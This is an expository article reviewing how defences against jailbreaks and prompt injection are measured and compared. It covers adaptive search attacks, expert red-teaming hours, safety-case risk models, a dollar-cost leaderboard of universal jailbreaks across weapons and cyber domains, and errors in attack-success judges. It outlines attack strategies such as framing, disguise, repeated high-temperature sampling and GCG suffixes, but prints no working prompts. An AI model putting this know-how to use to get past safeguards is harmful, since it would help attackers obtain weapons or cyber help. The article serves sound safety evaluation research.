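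As a group, people did better than the search program. Nasr and colleagues compared them on 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and for each scenario at least one contestant succeeded. But this compares one run of a program with the combined results of many people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

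The study also left out one promising kind of defence. In systems such as CaMeL, an agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material, so an injection can't change the plan. The attacks would certainly have failed against such systems in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that these systems suit only a limited range of tasks. Even so, the twelve failures don't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

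### What equal effort could mean

Tailored attacks expose weak defences well, but they are a poor way to rank them. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmark its inventors had used, sometimes with others added. This is a fair test of the inventors' claims, but the team warns that its numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". Making a model print a phrase is a different task from getting an agent to send an email, so the attack success rates of 100% against StruQ and 71% against PIGuard don't show which defence is stronger. Athalye and colleagues had the same difficulty with image defences, whose inventors had used different sets of pictures and different limits on the attacker.

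To rank defences, a tester would have to put equal effort into attacking each one. The simplest way is to allow the same number of queries against each. The AgentDojo results come close to this, since the same search program attacked eight of the defences with a limit of 800 queries. But equal queries don't guarantee equally good attacks. The program failed in 31% of the scenarios that people solved, and if it is bad at attacking one defence, that defence will look stronger than it is.

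Equal working time has a similar problem, because people differ in skill and don't try equally hard at every task. In the contest, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make injections succeed more often, so the successful submissions probably came from different or more practised people.

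Another possibility is equal thoroughness: the tester attacks each defence until further effort brings no improvement. Athalye and colleagues did this with images, running between 100 and 10,000 steps as needed. They also suggest trying several attacks on each picture and counting the best. Applied to harmful requests, with s(a, i) equal to 1 if attack a succeeds on request i and 0 if it fails, the success rate over n requests is

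(1/n) × Σᵢ maxₐ s(a, i)

If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the requests, each has a success rate of 50%, but this formula gives 100%, which is closer to what a real attacker could achieve. But this combined rate can only rise as testers add attacks, so a defence that attracts more attention from testers will tend to look weaker.

Attacks on text also make it hard to tell when an attack has reached its limit. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of their paper on the growing difficulty of adversarial problems, describes automated jailbreak optimisation as close to random search, so an attack that stops improving is weak evidence that the defence is strong. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but human attackers broke every defence in the comparison.

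Rando and colleagues argue that researchers can expose a danger in a real product by showing that an attack works, even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. To compare methods, however, they think researchers should choose a narrow problem with a formal definition, as the field did with small changes to pictures. They acknowledge the opposing view that researchers gave up such artificial limits on purpose, to study the attackers that real products face.

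Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a defence can be broken, so they don't restrict computing power and the question of equal effort doesn't arise. In cryptography, a system counts as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within 24 hours is far below that standard. Athalye and colleagues reason the same way on a smaller scale, arguing that a defence which takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one which takes one second.

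Every test has a limited budget, though, and the rates Nasr and colleagues published still depend on theirs. The search program was less successful against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, and they believe a larger budget would have closed the gap. The difference between one second and ten is trivial, but the difference between a day of expert work and several months could decide whether anyone bothers to attack, and a verdict of "broken" would not distinguish between the two.

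## The case for comparing what an attack costs

If determined attackers can break almost any defence eventually, it may be best to compare defences by how much time or money an attacker needs to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that a defender should aim to make attacks take enough time or money to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

### Hours of expert work

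The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to build a strong universal jailbreak. The jailbreak has to extract forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. By December 2025 the institute had broken every system it had tested, so counting the systems it broke would have shown no difference between them.

An expert broke one leading system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two attacks worked about equally well, but the second took roughly 40 times as long.

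Newer systems weren't always harder to break. Some recent releases could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Difficulty also depended on the kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, whereas jailbreaks for other harmful requests often took the institute much less time. Developers sometimes build a monitor for only one category of misuse, and a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary customers.

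More capable models weren't reliably more robust. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard capability test, with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much a developer invests in defences. Capability can even help the attacker, who may be able to converse with a strong model in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't read.

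The 40-fold gap comes from only two systems, and part of it reflects what was public at the time. Someone may originally have spent far more than 10 minutes finding the weakness in the first system. If the jailbreak for the second system became public, an attacker might need only minutes to use it, until the developer fixed the weakness. The figures also depend on the attacker. A different specialist might have needed 2 hours or 20, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

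### From hours to a safety requirement

An hour count doesn't show whether a defence is good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommend that developers decide first what their safeguards have to achieve. The process has five steps:

1. State the requirement, such as preventing users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model, and say which attackers it covers.
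2. List the safeguards. Some stop harmful answers, some keep attackers off the system altogether, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders collecting or checking some of it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably let outsiders review the reasoning.

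These steps don't establish how many hours are enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes setting thresholds on measured effectiveness, so that test results can determine whether a developer releases a model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out one way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

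Their example is a novice attacker with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then obtains as many answers as it can. The developer records how each member's number of answers grows with the time they spend evading safeguards.

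Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. The developer instead tells team members when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks to work out how much time to add.

The next step converts these times into risk. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and makes Q requests a day. With an unprotected model this takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes an additional E(r) days, the time spent evading them. The attacker is then as likely to succeed after the longer period as they would have been after the shorter one:

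p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R for the protected model, subtracts the R for a world without the model, and checks that the difference is below a threshold fixed in advance. In this model, safeguards work by delaying success until most attackers have given up.

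For example, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and makes 5 requests a day. Getting the answers from an unprotected model would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds a fifth of a day per answer, the total becomes 40 days. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 40, the safeguards prevent five out of six successful attacks. But if the attacker can spend seven hours finding one universal jailbreak that works for all 100 requests, the attack takes less than a day longer and the safeguards prevent almost none of them.

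An hour count is therefore of little use until the tester knows whether attackers must spend those hours once or repeatedly. In the example, the developer bans accounts and retrains its defences every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and both measures force attackers to repeat the work.

Clymer and colleagues would rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it. The red team should be more skilled than the novices, know at least as much about the safeguards, earn large sums for successes and own no shares in the developer. Testing continues after release, and the developer has a month to act if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared. The method doesn't suit harms that someone could cause within days or with a few answers.

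Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The red team measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards, but experts have to estimate how long real attackers would persist. The measured times are therefore a firmer basis for comparing two defences than the final risk figures.

### A leaderboard in dollars

FAR.AI replaced the expert with an automated search and measured the effort of an attack in dollars instead of hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

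The search used 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They consist of 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions that strengthen the framing, 17 ways of disguising the content and 6 fixed follow-up messages, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 framings, and ran the same 1,000 on every model. The leaderboard therefore reports costs for a fixed set of attacks. It leaves out methods that adjust an attack according to the target's responses, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale.

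The 360 harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 in each. Half are for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these requests. The other half openly state a harmful aim. Even without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once in ten tries, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI used a three-stage funnel, applied separately to each model and domain:

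1. Each combination faced 8 requests and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests. Those that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as universal jailbreaks.

The first stage filters out few effective jailbreaks. If each request is an independent trial, a combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing.

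Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A further 500 combinations put together by an experienced red-teamer broke the same two models more often and the other two not at all. Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search:

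| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

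Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any model, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that developers defend this domain best. When FAR.AI sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked 97% of the technical biology requests and all the openly harmful ones before Gemini began to answer. In the other four domains, it blocked less than 3%. But this kind of blocking can't fully explain robustness, because OpenAI's service blocked less than 3% of chemical requests this way and still no chemical jailbreak worked reliably on GPT-5.6 Sol.

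FAR.AI also turned its list of techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks when attacked with any of these techniques or readily discoverable combinations of them. Timm and colleagues chose attacks that some developers already defend against in their products, so a model that fails is weaker than it needs to be. Models that meet the standard may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the list. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts.

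### Unequal settings

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model, but some of the settings differed.

In the first stage, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, which limits how much a model works through a problem before answering. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest level. Timm and colleagues reply that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting handicapped only the two models that were never jailbroken. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* supports this for an earlier model, Grok 4.1 Fast, in which turning on reasoning coincided with a drop of almost 45 percentage points in the success rate of attacks spread over several messages.

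The maximum answer length also varied: 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Timm and colleagues, the lowest limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, and even those contained enough text to judge. A shorter limit would tend to hide successful attacks on Gemini, but Gemini still did badly.

A stronger objection is that FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three models in the week of 13 July. It used the newest version available in each round, but its summary dates Gemini's result to the later week. If Google had strengthened its filters in between, the leaderboard wouldn't show it.

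### How the price is calculated

Timm and colleagues calculate two kinds of price. The simpler one divides what FAR.AI spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices in the table are for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to a full test, and stops at the first combination that passes it. The expected cost is

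cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × F

The first factor, c, is the average price of one attempt. It depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes and on what the developer charges for access through its API, the interface that lets programs send requests to the model.

The term in brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. Every combination gets 8 screening attempts, and the share s that passes gets another 95. If one in ten passes, the average is 17.5.

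The full test uses 103 requests because the attacker wants to be fairly sure that a jailbreak is reliable. The calculation allows a 5% chance of accepting one that really works only 75% of the time, and requires an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. The standard formula for the sample size gives

[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements, and 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. With a gap of 0.05 the attacker would need 441 requests, and the estimated cost would rise roughly in proportion.

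On average, the attacker has to try N / W combinations, where N is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the sum of each one's chance of passing both tests. If 10 combinations out of 1,000 were certain to pass and the others certain to fail, the attacker would try about 100. To calculate the chance of passing the full test, Timm and colleagues count a success rate of 90% or more as a certain pass and 50% or less as a certain failure, with a sliding scale in between.

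F raises the price when the successful combinations resemble one another:

F = Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ / Σᵥ wᵥ²

Here wᵥ is combination v's chance of passing both tests, and ρᵤᵥ is the overlap between the techniques in u and v, from 0 for none to 1 for identical sets. Ten combinations that are equally likely to pass and have no shared techniques give F = 1, and ten copies of the same combination give F = 10.

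F is hard to defend as part of the cost, because Timm and colleagues' attacker draws combinations at random. The average number of draws before a success is the same whether the ten combinations that work are alike or different, although they reason that one slightly larger needle in a haystack is harder to find than many scattered ones. F makes more sense as a measure of how widely a model is exposed, since a developer may be able to fix ten versions of one trick at once.

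Which domain is Grok's weakest depends on the kind of price used. By simple division it is cyber, at $24, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The announcement also described $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology.

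When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screening test, both pass marks and the size of the full test, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the costs changed considerably. For an attacker who skips the screening, the median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini.

### The $14,200 floor

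When no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. In that case, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000, or about e^(−1000p). This falls to 5% when 1000p = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average.

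With W = 3 and F = 1, an attacker who skips the screening and runs 103 attempts on each of the 334 combinations would reach the published floor of $14,200 at about 41 cents per attempt. But FAR.AI gives the same floor for an attacker who screens first. If nothing passes the screening, that attacker makes only 8 attempts per combination, and each would have to cost about $5.30 to reach the floor. At 41 cents per attempt, the floor would be about $1,100.

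Even 41 cents per attempt is too high for some of the models. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on Grok 4.5, at $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks. The first stage alone took 40,000 attempts, so the average attempt cost at most 9 cents. At that price, the floor for Grok in biology should be no more than about $3,100, even without screening, but the table gives $14,200. All four models have the same floor despite different API prices, so it looks like a common cap rather than a calculation from each model's own prices.

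The broad ranking doesn't depend on this floor. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random combinations for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini, and probably make up less than 0.3% for the other two models. That suggests they are at least 20 times rarer for those two models than for Grok, and at least 6 times rarer than for Gemini, whatever the API prices. FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varies more than a hundredfold is much less well supported, because it compares an average of $58 with a floor calculated using a different formula.

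A floor also depends on how much testing was done, so it doesn't estimate the real cost. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the floor would have been $142,000 for the same defence. The real costs of attacking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both be far above the floor by different amounts, so it can't show which model is more expensive to attack. The floor applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first hundred.

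Other attacks can cost much less. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Yet The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the UK AI Security Institute developed one for cyber requests in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost $3,000. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger version. Citing OpenAI's safety document, the security company Penligent reported that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI then blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

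### What a price leaves out

Dollar costs depend on things unrelated to the defence. If a developer halves its API price, FAR.AI's measure of the cost of breaking its model also halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed. The formula also leaves out the work of collecting 67 techniques and writing software to combine them. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their prices assume an attacker who already has these tools, and say that for anyone else the figures indicate only relative difficulty.

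FAR.AI's leaderboard also leaves out account bans, which Clymer and colleagues include. Someone who sends hundreds of requests about weapons may lose their account long before finding a jailbreak, and getting another account may take longer than the search. The leaderboard may therefore understate the protection around a model whose developer bans users quickly. However, the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have up to $30,000, so a floor of $14,200 wouldn't put a jailbreak beyond that person's means.

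Counting computation avoids the dependence on API prices. *Risk Under Pressure* measures an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it uses within a fixed limit on queries. This puts ready-made prompts, prompts that another model refines and attacks calculated from a model's weights on one scale. The computation needed to break a model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Larger models gained much more protection against the calculated attacks than against ready-made prompts, so the ranking of two defences could depend on which attack the tester measured. Counting operations also leaves out human work, such as a week spent devising a prompt that takes almost no computation to run.

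An attacker also cares how well the model performs after a jailbreak. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish both how easily others can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and detailed enough to use, but not whether they were correct. Some earlier jailbreaks made models less capable, and a cheap jailbreak that produces wrong instructions is worth little to an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models improve, and they plan to assess capability more fully in later versions of the leaderboard.

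## The case that most success rates cannot be compared

Shared suites, tailored attacks and cost estimates all rely on counting successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that these counts often measure different things, or measure them badly, and so can't show which of two systems is safer.

They compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know how the drug would work for future patients, so they use the trial's survival rate to estimate the rate among all such patients. Statisticians call that unknown rate the estimand. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, they would have estimated two different quantities, and adding more patients wouldn't have made the comparison fair.

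### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate is also an estimate, but testers often don't specify what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues propose doing so with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criteria, s. For a request P and an answer R, s(R; P) is 1 if the answer is one the system should not have given, and 0 otherwise. These are the ideal criteria, as an expert who never made mistakes would apply them.
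- The distribution of goals, 𝒟. This describes which harmful requests attackers make and how common each one is.
- The conditions, C. These cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

For an attacker who gets one try, the estimand α is the probability that an attack on a request drawn from 𝒟 succeeds under these criteria and conditions. Testers can't observe α directly, so they estimate it using a finite list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a fallible judge in place of s.

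Two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a sound measurement of its estimand. A precise definition isn't enough, because a tester could define an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure the rate of such answers perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

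Running the same test on both systems doesn't guarantee that either requirement is met. If one developer has trained its model on the test's requests, the test no longer measures the same thing for both models. Identical tests aren't always necessary, either. A fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French needs one definition but different test materials. This is a problem for fixed attack suites, which standardise the procedure without ensuring that it measures both systems equally well.

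### One success in 392 tries

The main example of incoherent estimands is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Their attack left the harmful request unchanged but varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and it had a success rate of 0.89. GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, had a rate of 0.31.

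The first attack sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring program chose the most promising answer for the judge to assess. This is close to counting a request as successful if any of the 392 answers succeeds. For GCG, Huang and colleagues refined the added string over 500 steps but sampled only one answer.

If a single try succeeds with probability p, all K independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 392, a request that works once in a hundred tries would count as a success about 98% of the time. If every request had the same chance, a success rate of 0.56% per answer would be enough to produce the reported 0.89. The figures therefore don't show that the first attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG credit for any success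 among 392 of the 500 strings it produced along the way.

They also repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, sampling 49 answers per request at each temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, while giving others a small chance where they had practically none before. These changes cancelled out in the single-answer average, but over repeated tries the small chances produced successes. Two defences with the same single-try rate can therefore differ greatly against an attacker who keeps trying.

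Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a specialised attack. In a large study, Chu and colleagues gave 17 attacks about 50 tries per request, but their baseline sent each request only once, with no attack, and succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each with no attack, the success rate was 83%. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

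The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judges were different. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature to 2.0, twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues had tried, and some of the 160 requests were the mild ones that no reasonable policy would forbid. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) later put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at a less extreme temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. The model never complied when it gave one answer per request. When it gave 100, an automated judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42%.

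Llama 2 dates from 2023, and repetition may achieve less against newer models. In Luo and Han's tests, it barely helped against Claude Sonnet 4.

The names of the measures don't reveal these differences. Chouldechova and colleagues found two studies that both reported a "Top-1" success rate. One counted a request as successful if any of the attack's variants worked on it. The other calculated a separate rate for each variant and reported the highest, which can give a much lower figure. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as successful only if all k tries on it succeed. An attack that works on 90% of tries would score almost 100% if one success in ten tries were enough, but about 35% if all ten had to succeed.

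### Mistakes by the judge

Even if two success rates are meant to measure comparable things, one or both may be poor measurements, for example because of the requests used. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests behind this result and concluded that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Differences between topics can also be misleading, because a topic tested with easier requests will look less well defended.

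The other cause is the judge. Its true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share α of all attempts and failures make up 1 − α, so on average the reported rate is

expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time (α = 0.5), and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected measured success rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. The second system appears safer, although both are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

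The formula can be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α, which rises with α as long as TPR is greater than FPR. In that case, if an imperfect judge has the same TPR and FPR on two systems, it makes the gap between them look smaller but doesn't change their order.

Changing the judge has sometimes reversed which model has the higher success rate. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

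Repeated tries increase the chance that a judging error counts as a success. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that every additional answer is another chance for a false positive. False positives accumulate over repeated tries in the same way as real successes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives harmful help would appear to be jailbroken on 98% of requests after 392 tries at each.

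### How accurate the judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One of them, HarmBench's, is a trained classifier. The other five rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from the judging methods.

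The first set contained 400 answers from four models. JADES was the most accurate judge, matching the human labels 92.3% of the time. It divides each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, matched the labels 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier matched them 88.3% of the time.

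The second set was harder. It contained 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JADES was 95.2% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but calling every answer a failure would have scored 78%. Only 64.7% of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successes were labelled that way by people. These figures imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes.

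The reported rate of 26% was still fairly close to the true rate of 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. With a stronger defence, where only 2% of the answers were real successes, the same error rates would have given a reported rate of about 13%. False positives therefore matter most for the strongest defences, although a judge should make fewer of them on plain refusals, which were not in this set.

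The team that made each set of answers had also developed one of the six judges, which might have given that judge an advantage. But JADES came first on both sets, including the one made by a rival team. Mu also ran the judges on a shared language model, so some weren't in their original form.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) was much more pessimistic. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers and found that several common judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection. But it included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the easy cases, so the results can't be compared with Mu's accuracy figures. They do show how unreliable an apparent success can be. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variations of a request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Using several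 judges together didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests, and judged the answers in three ways. One method looked for phrases typical of refusals, another used a trained classifier, and the third used the language model Qwen3 to apply StrongReject's written criteria. The table gives three of the results.

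| Test | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests translated into less common languages, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Requests placed in a fictional story, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain requests asked 100 times, Llama 2 only | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack was the most successful of the eight according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. Answers from one model, Vicuna, explain part of the gap. In 31 of the 50 cases checked, the model merely translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker.

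The ranking of the models changed much less from judge to judge than the ranking of the attacks. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the most vulnerable under all three judges, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. A poor judge may therefore still identify the weakest of several models if the differences between them are large enough.

Smaller differences are less reliable. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated o1's responses safe about 87.5% of the time and Claude's 78.9%. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce so large a gap only about 4 times in 1,000. After people checked the answers, the figures rose to 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, a gap that chance could easily explain. The judge had underestimated Claude's safety more than o1's.

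### Noise at every stage

Beyer and colleagues also found problems in the steps before judging. Sets of harmful requests are usually small, with 100 to 500 items, and some studies use as few as 40. If 75 out of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Two defences with reported rates of 45% and 55% on such a set might be equally strong.

Success rates also depend on how testers run the attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable software settings, varying details such as the formatting around the user's message and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. In another test, on Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests after 250 steps when the runs accounted for one invisible token that the model expects at the start of its answer, and on 63% when they didn't.

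Finally, Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges assess more than five million answers. The gap between the resulting success rates varied by attack and by model, reaching about 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Without human labels, they couldn't determine which judge was wrong, but at least one must have been.

They also consider the case for tolerating this noise. Small tests need fewer resources and can still show that a method works if its effect is large. Research on image generation advanced quickly despite criticism of its measures. These arguments suggest that noisy tests can be useful, but they don't help someone choose between two defences whose scores differ by only a few points. Chouldechova and colleagues argue from examples and don't count how many published comparisons fail their requirements. They exempt tests that only look for weaknesses,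 without measuring them, from these requirements.

### The judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues published enough detail about their judge to test these ideas on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The judge has three automated evaluators, which score whether an answer complies, whether it is relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful only if the answer passes all three.

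To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. They then relabelled the 84 answers on which they and the judge disagreed, without seeing the earlier label or the judge's verdict. The judge matched the final labels on 89.0% of answers. It wrongly counted 8 of 354 failures as successes (2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 successes (23.6%, down from 28.5% before the relabelling). Because the team reviewed only the disagreements, it could correct labels in the judge's favour but couldn't find mistakes that it and the judge had both made.

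The leaderboard's bar for a universal jailbreak is 75%. For an attack that really works 95% of the time, the formula gives

0.764 × 0.95 + 0.023 × 0.05 ≈ 0.73

so a highly reliable jailbreak could fall just short of the bar. At these error rates, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time for its expected score to reach 75%.

The miss rate was highest in biology, at 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. This may also help explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any model, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Google's service blocked almost all of the biology requests before Gemini could answer, and combinations chosen by an expert passed the bar in biology ten times on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

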